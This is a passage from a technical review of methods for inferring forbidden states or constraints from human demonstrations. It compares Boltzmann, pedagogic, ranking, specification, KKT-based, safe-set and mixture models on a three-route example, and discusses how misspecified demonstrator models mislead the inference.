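If people choose a route once, with the probabilities the model predicts at β = 1, and then stick to it, their repeated trips are not independent evidence. When nothing is forbidden, 26% of them settle on y. After twenty trips by one of these people, the observer is almost certain that x is forbidden and 93% sure that z is. The correct probabilities are still 78% and 53%, as they were after the first trip, because only that trip was a choice. Another 4% of people settle on z and make the observer almost certain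 that both x and y are forbidden.

Watching the same person for longer makes the error worse, but watching other people corrects it, because the chance that five people with independent habits all avoid x is only 0.2%. An observer who suspects habits should therefore rely on the number of people who avoid x rather than the number of trips.

Most people probably fall somewhere between choosing afresh on every trip and always repeating their last route. Suppose a person repeats their last route 80% of the time and otherwise chooses afresh. The first trip through y multiplies the odds of {x} against no constraint by 3.39, but each repeat multiplies them by only 1.15, because most repeats would have happened with or without the constraint. Twenty trips through y then favour {x} by 45 to one, instead of the 4 × 10¹⁰ to one that twenty independent choices would give.

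A cruder remedy is to temper the likelihood by raising it to a power η between zero and one. Twenty trips then count as 20η trips. If the person never reconsiders, η = 1/20 gives the right answer, but in general the observer has to guess η. Tempering weakens the evidence against every cell, whereas assuming a lower β strengthens the evidence against unattractive ones.

Tempering doesn't solve the other problems. If the demonstrator doesn't know about x, the odds of a false ban still grow without limit, only more slowly. Tempering also doesn't protect against violations, because a likelihood of zero raised to a positive power is still zero.

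### Demonstrators who are teaching

People who know that someone is learning from them may choose routes that make their meaning clear. In experiments first presented in 2016, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, compared people who were performing a task with people who were teaching it. They model a teacher as someone who picks a demonstration with probability proportional to

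P(right answer | demonstration)^α

where the learner computes the probability by assuming an ordinary Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, and α describes how carefully the teacher chooses.

In this model, with the three routes and α = β = 1, teachers have more reason to visit unattractive cells. If only x is forbidden, an ordinary demonstrator goes through z on 12% of trips. A teacher does so on 21%, because going through z proves it is allowed.

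In one experiment, about sixty people crossed a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or lost them two points, and they knew which. Some only had to earn points, while others, the teachers, also earned a bonus based on how well another person did on a new grid after watching them. The teachers visited a greater variety of coloured tiles and made an average of 1.38 return visits to places on the grid, compared with 0.10 for the rest. Both groups earned about the same reward. A standard reward-learning algorithm, which assumed no teaching, inferred the true rewards more accurately from the teachers' paths than from the others'.

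An observer inferring hard constraints should benefit too, because it can no longer wrongly forbid any safe tile the teacher visits. But the teacher's looping could mislead an observer that also fits β. Loops look like carelessness, so the fitted β falls, and the observer then treats the teacher's absence from unattractive tiles as stronger evidence of a constraint than it is.

An observer that tries to account for teaching can infer too much when the demonstrator isn't teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that knows it may use the pavement and wants to know whether it may walk on the grass. If both are allowed, a person who isn't teaching is equally likely to take either, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If the person takes the pavement, a robot that assumes teaching therefore concludes that the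 grass is forbidden, which is much too strong a conclusion if the person wasn't teaching.

In the three-route task, an observer who sees five trips through y and assumes the demonstrator isn't teaching is 65% sure that z is forbidden. An observer who assumes the demonstrator is teaching is 77% sure, because if z were open, a teacher would have been more likely to show it.

Milli and Dragan prove that one of the two possible mistakes is never worse than the other, provided the observer and the demonstrator both want the observer to succeed:

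1. A teacher does at least as well as an ordinary demonstrator when the observer assumes no teaching, because that is the observer the teacher is trying to help.
2. With an ordinary demonstrator, the observer who assumes no teaching does at least as well as one who assumes it, because the first has the right model.
3. It follows that failing to recognise a teacher is at least as safe as seeing a teacher who isn't there.

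They then tested both observers on the coloured-tile data from Ho and colleagues. The observer that assumes no teaching did better with people who weren't teaching, as expected. It also did slightly better with those who were, although that difference could be due to chance. One likely reason is that people who try to teach do so in different ways. The teaching model fit better for only 70% of the people asked to teach, while the ordinary model fit better for 90% of the others.

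Giving the observer a mixture of the two models did not help, even though the mixture predicted people's moves far better. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen in a small example with two hypotheses and three possible observations. Two of the observations identify the correct hypothesis, and the third is ambiguous. One model predicts the unambiguous observations well, which improves its overall fit but does not affect the inference. The other fits worse overall but more accurately estimates the relative probability of the ambiguous observation under the two hypotheses, so its inferences are better. The printed proof includes an extra factor of 2/3 for the second model, but the corrected value of 4/27 is still better than the first model's 1/8.

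### What is known about wrong choice models

The theory of how such errors affect inference is about learning rewards. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines when an observer with unlimited data can learn a good reward despite misdescribing the demonstrator. An observer who assumes Boltzmann-rationality learns a reward with the correct optimal policies as long as the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. To rank all policies correctly, the observer needs a demonstrator who really is Boltzmann-rational, although the observer's value of β can be wrong. An observer who assumes perfect optimality is not guaranteed to learn a good reward if that assumption is wrong in any way.

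Constraint inference with limited data does not tolerate a wrong β the way reward learning can. A learned reward can change scale to compensate for the error, but when the reward is fixed, the error affects the inferred constraints.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how large the errors in the learned reward can be. If the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or how the environment responds to actions, the learned reward can be almost unrelated to the true one.

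The discount factor shows why. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, and pay the demonstrator γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′. With discount factor γ, these payments cancel along the trajectory except for a term that depends on the starting state, so they have no effect on behaviour. An observer who assumes γ therefore cannot tell whether they are part of the reward. With a different discount factor γ′, the sum has an extra part:

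(γ − γ′) Σₜ γ′ᵗ Φ(sₜ₊₁)

However close the two discount factors are, a large enough Φ makes this part outweigh the rest of the reward.

This argument depends on being able to add arbitrarily large rewards, which an observer who already knows the reward cannot do. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards can remove their negative results. In constraint inference, a slightly wrong discount factor changes the values only slightly, so the evidence from each trip also changes only slightly.

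They also show that two opposite rewards can both affect behaviour so little that the demonstrator acts almost at random under either. A tiny error in the choice model is then enough for inference to mistake one for the other. This result is closer to constraint inference, where the same can happen with two constraint sets that predict nearly the same behaviour, such as {x} and {x, z}. Suppose only x is forbidden, and the person uses z on 1% of trips instead of the 12% that the model predicts at β = 1. On average they avoid z 99 times before using it, and by then the odds that z is also forbidden have grown by a factor of nearly 300,000.

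In 2022, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan had shown that small, carefully chosen biases can cause large errors in the reward. More hopefully, they also showed that under certain assumptions this error is at most proportional to the error in the human model. Skalse and Abate object that these assumptions include a single best-fitting reward, which is rare in practice, and a technical condition that may not hold in ordinary cases. They also criticise the measure of error, because two rewards can be numerically close and still rank policies in opposite orders.

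In simulations published in 2021, Chan, Critch and Dragan found that treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy can be worse than learning nothing from them. But if the observer knows the bias, a biased person can reveal more about the reward than a perfectly rational one. The same should sometimes be true of constraints, since a person who wanders into unattractive places shows that those places are not forbidden.

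None of this work measures how a demonstrator's ignorance, risk aversion, habits or teaching affect the posterior over constraints. Most of the evidence on constraints concerns other mismatches. Liu and colleagues describe a method by Xu and Liu that was more robust than others when random or adversarial noise disturbed simulated robots, but the mismatch there was in the model of the environment, not of the demonstrator. Liu and colleagues also list mismatched rewards as an open problem and note that most tests still use simulations.

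### Checking the fit and measuring choices

An observer can check the best-fitting model by comparing its predictions with the demonstrations. This works well when people use every route but not in the predicted proportions. With every cell open, the person who values x at −4 makes about 24 trips in a hundred through x, 67 through y and 9 through z, while the model predicts 71, 26 and 4. The person has used every cell, so no constraint set can explain the difference. The observer therefore knows that the reward or the choice model is wrong.

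The check fails for someone who has never noticed x, because they go through y on 88% of trips and through z on 12%, the same split the model predicts for {x}. An observer who looks only at totals can also miss habits. A group of people who each chose a route once and never changed may together produce the predicted 71, 26 and 4 trips. The observer has to look at each person separately to see that they always repeat their previous route, whereas the model predicts a repeat on 57% of trips.

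Some failures are easier to spot, such as when a person walks through a door that isn't on the robot's map. Freedman and colleagues point out that a choice the robot's model ruled out proves that its list of the person's options is wrong. They recommend that the robot then fall back on some safe behaviour.

Another approach is to learn the choice model from people. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that an observer cannot recover both a reward and a choice model from one set of behaviour just by choosing the simplest joint explanation. The observer therefore needs some data for which the constraints are already known, such as trips across a calibration floor on which everything is permitted.

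The observer can estimate p directly by counting, instead of fitting β on such a floor. If people take x on 24 of 100 trips when they are free to, then p is about 0.24, whether they dislike stairs, fear ice or mostly fail to notice the passage. Five later trips that avoid x then multiply the odds of a ban by about 4 instead of 450. With even prior odds, the observer ends up 80% sure of a ban instead of 99.8%.

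The count has to come from similar people in a similar place, and using it still assumes that trips are independent. If the 24 trips all came from one group of people who know about x, the observer needs to know whether the five later trips came from that group. For a new floor, the observer again needs a model to predict how often people would use each route, and that model relies on assumptions about their tastes, knowledge and care.

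## Likelihoods that assume something else about the demonstrator

The likelihoods so far all require predicting how often the demonstrator would use a route if it were open, which is hard to get right. Several methods replace this prediction with a different assumption. They can lead to completely different conclusions about x and z from the same trips.

### Ranked demonstrations

Papadimitriou and Brown ask a person to sort demonstrations into groups, such as good, bad and very bad. Their method, PBICRL, models the person's judgement of the trips instead of the demonstrator's choice among routes. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds of preferring one option to another grow exponentially with the difference in their value. The log-likelihood of a set of constraints and penalties θ is

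log L(θ) = Σ log [ exp(βr̄ᵢ − m) / (exp(βr̄ᵢ − m) + exp(βr̄ⱼ)) ]

The sum covers every pair in which trajectory i is in a better group than trajectory j. Here r̄ is a trajectory's average reward per step, including any penalties in θ, and m is a margin that depends on the two groups. So θ fits well if each trajectory in a better group has an average reward per step at least m higher than that of each trajectory in a worse group.

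Suppose each route in the three-route task is a single step, β is 1 and there is no margin, and a person ranks a trip through y above a trip through x. If x has no penalty, the probability of this ranking under the model is only 27%, because x has the higher reward. With a penalty of 4 on x, the probability is 95%, so this one comparison multiplies the odds that x has the penalty by 3.5. Ranking y above z multiplies the odds that z has the same penalty by only 1.13, because y has a higher reward than z even without the penalty.

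The formula has no partition function, so PBICRL doesn't have to solve the task again for each candidate. The observer can count once how many steps each trip spends in each candidate region, then reuse the counts for every proposed penalty.

The drawback is that PBICRL learns nothing from the places a demonstrator never goes. Five trips through y, with no other trips to compare them to, are no evidence about x or z. To learn that x is off limits, PBICRL needs someone to go through x and someone to recognise that this was wrong. In the experiments, trained simulated agents supplied the bad trips, but collecting them from real machines or people could be dangerous.

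The margins add information that a ranking alone doesn't give, which is how much worse one trip is than another. Papadimitriou and Brown give the example of a small grid with two kinds of bad cell, one slightly worse than the other. Even a complete set of pairwise comparisons doesn't show that the good path is far better than both bad ones. If m is 3 in the comparison of y with x, a penalty of 4 on x gives the ranking a probability of only one half, because it makes x exactly 3 units worse than y. A larger penalty on x fits the ranking much better.

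The person first compares the sizes of the gaps between groups, for instance by saying that the gap between bad and very bad is about four times the gap between good and bad. To choose the margins, the researchers then run the inference with several sets and keep the one that best reproduces this ratio.

The first test of PBICRL used a simulated point moving across a plane, with three groups of 60 trips each. Entering the two forbidden regions carried penalties of 10 and 100. Without margins, PBICRL identified both regions and no false ones. A similar method without on/off variables for the constraints gave weight to features that were not constraints. Tuning the margins brought the inferred penalties closer to the true ones. A second test used a simulated robot arm with penalties of 20 and 100.

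I would be cautious about the inferred penalty sizes. If large penalties put every pair in the right order, still larger ones always fit slightly better, so the rankings set a lower limit on the penalties but no upper limit. Margins raise the lower limit. The accuracy of the results may therefore be partly due to where the random walk started and how long it ran.

The posterior is also likely to be overconfident, because the likelihood treats all comparisons between trips as independent. Three groups of 60 trips produce 10,800 comparisons, but the person made only 180 decisions about where to put a trip. One misplaced trip affects 120 comparisons.

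In two further tests, simulated robots ran along a line and received a penalty beyond a certain point, which PBICRL had to locate. The true boundaries were at 8 and 10 units, and PBICRL's typical errors were about 0.3 and 0.4. The method from *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* was off by about 8 and 10 units because it put the boundary close to where the robots started. PBICRL took under an hour, and the other method took about six. The comparison is a little unfair because PBICRL received 100 good and 100 bad trips with labels, while the other method received 200 good trips, some of which crossed the boundary, without labels showing which.

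### Satisfying a task specification

Some rules apply to a whole trajectory. For example, a robot that gets wet may have to dry off before it reaches its charger, and no list of forbidden cells can express this. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2018) infer such rules, which they call specifications and define as any property that a trajectory either satisfies or fails.

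Their likelihood depends on how much more often the demonstrator satisfies the specification than chance would. Suppose that someone acting at random would satisfy it on a fraction q of trips, and that the demonstrator satisfies it on a fraction f. The principle of maximum entropy then changes the random person's behaviour as little as possible. Every satisfying trip becomes f/q times as probable as before, and every failing trip (1 − f)/(1 − q) times. For n trips, the likelihood is proportional to

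exp( n [ f log(f/q) + (1 − f) log((1 − f)/(1 − q)) ] )

The expression in square brackets is the KL divergence between the two success rates. The method rejects any specification that the demonstrator satisfies less often than chance.

In the three-route task, a random person avoids x on two thirds of trips, so each trip through y multiplies the odds of "never use x" by 1.5. It does the same for "never use z", and it multiplies the odds of a ban on both by 3. After five trips, x and z are each forbidden with probability 0.97. The trajectory formula gives the same numbers at β = 0, because neither calculation uses the reward. Someone who avoids z only because it is slow therefore appears to be following a rule.

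The method can still favor a rule that the demonstrator has broken. After nineteen trips through y and one through x, "never use x" is about 125 times as likely as no rule, whereas the hard likelihood would eliminate it. The observer doesn't need to choose a penalty, because the demonstrator's success rate determines their assumed reliability. However, the method fits that rate separately for each specification, which gives every candidate some extra freedom to match the data.

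The size principle applies here too, so among specifications that the demonstrator always satisfies, the one that is hardest to satisfy by chance wins.

### Programs as explanations

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* combines task satisfaction with a model of how the demonstrator chooses a plan. Its hypotheses are short computer programs that turn a scene into a list of goals, such as putting every circle in a corner. They can also include constraints on how the goals are achieved, such as gripping boxes by their handles. The demonstrator first chooses a plan, a sequence of objects to pick up and put down, with a Boltzmann preference for efficient plans. They then carry it out in any way that satisfies the goals and constraints, with each way roughly equally likely.

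The paper derives this second step from Boltzmann choice by letting β approach zero. It calls this the "zero-temperature limit", although β is the inverse of the temperature, so the temperature approaches infinity. The paper takes this limit for speed, because a Boltzmann model of every movement would need a new plan from each moment of the recording under each hypothesis, whereas checking whether a trajectory satisfies a program is fast.

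Under the assumption of near-uniform execution, a demonstration can provide strong evidence for a rule that takes no extra effort to follow. Suppose a person carries a mug across a table and keeps it upright. If only one in fifty unconstrained ways of moving the mug would keep it upright, the demonstration multiplies the odds of an "upright" rule by 50, even though holding the mug upright takes no longer. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues make the same comparison with chance. An earlier version of the likelihood left out the number of satisfying trajectories, so a demonstration that obeyed a rule on execution provided no evidence for that rule.

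The method uses a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, to propose candidate programs. A planner scores them, and the model revises its proposals based on the scores. In one example, the true task was to move the smallest object to the centre, and the smallest object in the first scene was an orange triangle. After one demonstration, the leading hypotheses were to move the triangle, the orange objects or the orange triangle. After three demonstrations in different scenes, the leading hypothesis was correct.

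*Rational Inverse Reasoning* reports tests on 35 simulated tabletop tasks. On the 25 easier ones, with three demonstrations each, the inferred programs succeeded in 59% of new scenes, compared with 22% for the language model's unscored proposals.

The drawback is that the model assigns zero probability to any demonstration that doesn't reach the goal. In the paper's example, a person holds a mug over a coaster but moves away without putting it down, so the observer can never infer that they were trying to put it on the coaster. A demonstration that breaks an execution constraint should likewise rule out that constraint, as under any hard likelihood.

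If the person first puts the mug in the wrong place and then moves it to the coaster, the correct hypothesis is not ruled out, because the detour only makes the plan inefficient. But its likelihood may be very small. The settings listed for the tabletop tasks add a penalty of 80 units for each extra pick-up and use β = 0.5 for plans. Taken at face value, these settings make a plan with one unnecessary pick-up e⁴⁰ times less likely than the same plan without it. The observer would then probably prefer a program that requires both placements.

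### Paths that no small change would improve

Chou and colleagues have developed a series of methods for continuous movement that assume only local optimality. They use the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at a locally optimal solution of a well-behaved constrained problem. Write the unknown constraint as g(x) ≤ 0, so that g is positive inside the obstacle. Leaving out known constraints, the conditions at each point of the path are

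∇cost + λ∇g = 0, λ ≥ 0, λg = 0

The multiplier λ measures how hard the path presses against the constraint. The last condition allows λ to be positive only where g is zero, which is on the obstacle's edge. If the known cost doesn't explain a bend in the path, the path must be touching an edge at that point.

*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* uses the sum of squared distances between successive points as the cost. For someone who can move freely in any direction, the conditions become

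xₜ₊₁ − 2xₜ + xₜ₋₁ = (λ/2) ∇g(xₜ)

Suppose a walker passes through (0, 0), (1, 0.5) and (2, 0). The left-hand side at the middle point is (0, −1), which points straight down. The middle point is therefore on the obstacle's edge, which is horizontal there, and the obstacle is directly below. For a vehicle that can't move freely, the equation has extra terms for its dynamics.

A 2022 method by Chou, Wang and Berenson fits a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions, to these points and directions. The posterior gives a mean and standard deviation for g at every location. The probability that a location is safe is Φ(−mean / standard deviation), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The active-learning paper prints this formula without the minus sign, which would swap safe and unsafe places. The uncertainty is small near edges that a demonstrator has touched and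 grows with distance from them.

The active-learning method, published in December 2025, uses this uncertainty to decide which demonstrations to request:

1. Draw several plausible constraint functions from the posterior.
2. On the edge of each one, find the point where the posterior is least certain.
3. Choose a start and a goal on either side of that point, so that the shortest path between them is likely to press against the edge there. The edge may curve towards the path or away from it, so the method prepares one pair for each case.
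4. Collect the new demonstrations, update the posterior and repeat.

For a simulated wheeled vehicle and the hardest of three obstacle shapes, the method misjudged about 11 of 2,500 test points, compared with 127 when it picked starts and goals at random. For a simulated quadcopter, it misjudged 0.8% of points, compared with 5.8% with random picks. Most of the errors with random picks were near the edges. The demonstrations came from an optimiser that solved the problem the method assumes, so these tests don't show how the method copes with a person's unsteady path, where it could mistake a wobble for contact with an obstacle.

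Local optimality compares a path only with nearby paths. A walker who goes through y and could not improve the route by shifting it slightly is locally optimal whether or not x is open. The five trips are therefore no evidence about whether x is open, even though x is the better route. So the method will miss a real ban on x, but it also won't infer a ban when the walker just didn't know about x.

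### Better paths as synthetic violations

Zhang and colleagues combine the KKT conditions with evidence from routes the demonstrator passed up. Their method first learns the system's dynamics from the demonstrations, then trains a neural network ĉ to represent the constraint. The network's output is negative for permitted states and actions and positive for forbidden ones.

One part of the training applies the KKT conditions to each recorded step. It penalises the network if the forces on the path don't balance, if it marks a demonstrated step as forbidden, or if a step far from the edge has a large multiplier. A further term favours values of ĉ close to zero. Solving for the multipliers of a whole trajectory would be awkward when training on small random batches of steps, so the method sets

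λ = λ_max σ(ĉ)

where σ is the logistic function, which rises from zero to one. This is only an approximation. At the edge, where ĉ is zero, λ is always half its maximum, however hard the path presses, so the network has to express the difference through the slope of ĉ.

These conditions concern only the steps the demonstrator took. To learn about other places, the method uses its model of the dynamics to generate better nearby paths and treats them as violations, so nobody has to break the rule. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with ICSDICE (2024), an earlier offline method that needs a fixed data set, which may include real violations. In simulated control tasks, their method learned safer constraints from less data than existing offline methods.

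These synthetic violations bring back the assumption of perfect optimisation. If the route through x is close enough to y for the model to generate it, the method will treat x as forbidden. The model will never generate z, which is worse. An error in the learned dynamics can also create a false ban. The model may generate a shortcut that the vehicle could not have taken, and the method then counts the demonstrator's failure to take it as evidence of a rule.

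Q-values offer a different way to exploit near-optimal behaviour. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the 2026 reward-learning method, works with the Q-values as the unknowns. Given the Q-values, the reward follows by subtraction:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)]

This avoids solving the task again for every candidate reward. In constraint inference, the penalty would be the known reward minus the inferred reward. For the nineteen trips through y and one through x, matching the observed ratio at β = 1 gives x a penalty of 3.9. The best-fitting penalty under the trajectory formula is almost the same, at 3.8. But no trip used z, so its Q-value could be arbitrarily low, and only the prior would keep its penalty finite.

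### Assuming only that demonstrations are safe

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, assume very little about the demonstrators, only that each kept their expected costs within the shared limits. The observer doesn't know what any of them wanted.

This is enough to guarantee that some new behaviour is safe. The expected cost is a weighted sum of features, such as how often a car tailgates or how far it strays from its lane. If two policies have expected costs of 3 and 5, a planner that picks each of them half the time has an expected cost of 4. So if both policies are within the limit, the mixture is too, whatever the limit and the weights are. The same holds for any policy whose average features equal those of some mixture of the demonstrators' policies. These policies form the safe set, which a planner can search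 for the best policy for a new task.

The safe set can include behaviour that nobody has shown. If one safe driver is within a metre of the car ahead on 2% of steps and another, otherwise identical, on 4%, a policy that is that close on 3% of steps is also safe. But if each cell of a floor is a separate feature, no mixture of trips through y enters x, so the set cannot include a route through x until someone has entered x.

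Staying outside the safe set is a precaution, not evidence of a ban. The assumption includes no rule for how a demonstrator chooses among safe options, so its likelihood is the same for every constraint set that the demonstrations obey and zero for the rest. Each of the four sets still has probability 1/4 after five trips through y or five thousand.

Lindner and colleagues assume optimality only to prove that if demonstrators act nearly optimally in enough varied tasks, the safe set grows until a planner confined to it loses almost no reward. The assumption ensures that the demonstrations eventually cover all useful behavior, but the safety guarantee doesn't depend on it. If demonstrators avoid a safe behavior out of ignorance, dislike or habit, the safe set may be too small, but it won't become unsafe. A demonstration that violates a constraint can make it unsafe, because it enlarges the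 set and later demonstrations can't shrink it.

### Several kinds of demonstrator

Shah and colleagues keep the exponential rule but let people differ in what they want. Their method, MOCI, gives a trajectory the probability

P(ξ | C) = Σₖ πₖ exp(Rₖ(ξ)) · 1[ξ permitted] / Zₖ(C)

where πₖ is the share of trips by people of kind k, and Rₖ is their reward. The constraint set C is the same for everyone. The method repeats three steps. It computes how probable it is that each trip came from each kind of person, refits the shares and rewards using these probabilities, and then adds the forbidden cells that most improve the fit to all the trips.

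Suppose the observer knows that one person in five hates stairs and values x at −10, while the others value it at −2. A trip through y then multiplies the odds of {x} against no constraint by 2.3 instead of 3.39, because the person might hate stairs. Five trips by five different people favour the ban by 64 to one, compared with 450 to one if everyone valued x at −2.

If one person makes all five trips, the trips favour the ban by only about 5 to 1, and further trips barely change this, because the person's taste is the same each time. MOCI's formula doesn't account for this, because it draws a new kind of person for every trip. With the same known tastes, twenty trips by one person would make a ban about 17 million times as likely as no constraint under MOCI. An observer who knows who made each trip should therefore sum over kinds of people once per person.

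MOCI also learns the rewards from the same trips, so it uses features that cells share to tell a ban from a dislike. If a walker seeks out grass everywhere else but goes around one lawn, a dislike of grass can't be the reason.

Fitting a second kind of person barely reduced the error in the inferred constraints and made each trajectory only about 3% more probable. The observer has to choose the number of kinds in advance. The method blends different tastes into one distorted reward if that number is too low, and splits one taste into redundant groups if it is too high. Shah and colleagues suggest a model that infers the number. A full posterior would also have to average over the rewards and the membership of each group.

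### Five trips through y under each model

The table applies each assumption to five trips through y, with equal priors on the four constraint sets. Where a method doesn't compute a posterior, the figures are what its assumption would imply. A value of 0.50 means the trips have not changed the prior.

| Model of the demonstrator | Further assumption or data | x forbidden | z forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
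| Trajectory formula | Known reward, β = 1 | 0.998 | 0.65 |
| Ranked demonstrations | No other trips to compare | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ranked demonstrations | Five rankings of y above x, penalty of 4 | 0.998 | 0.50 |
| Task specification | Random choice as the baseline | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Plan, then uniform execution | Each route is a separate plan, β = 1 | 0.998 | 0.65 |
| Plan, then uniform execution | All routes carry out the same plan | 0.97 | 0.97 |
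| Local optimality | x and z are out of reach of small changes to y | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Better paths as violations | The x route is close to y | treated as forbidden | no evidence |
| Safety alone | None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mixture with known tastes | Five people, each with a one-in-five chance of hating x | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Mixture with known tastes | One person, with the same chance | 0.83 | 0.65 |
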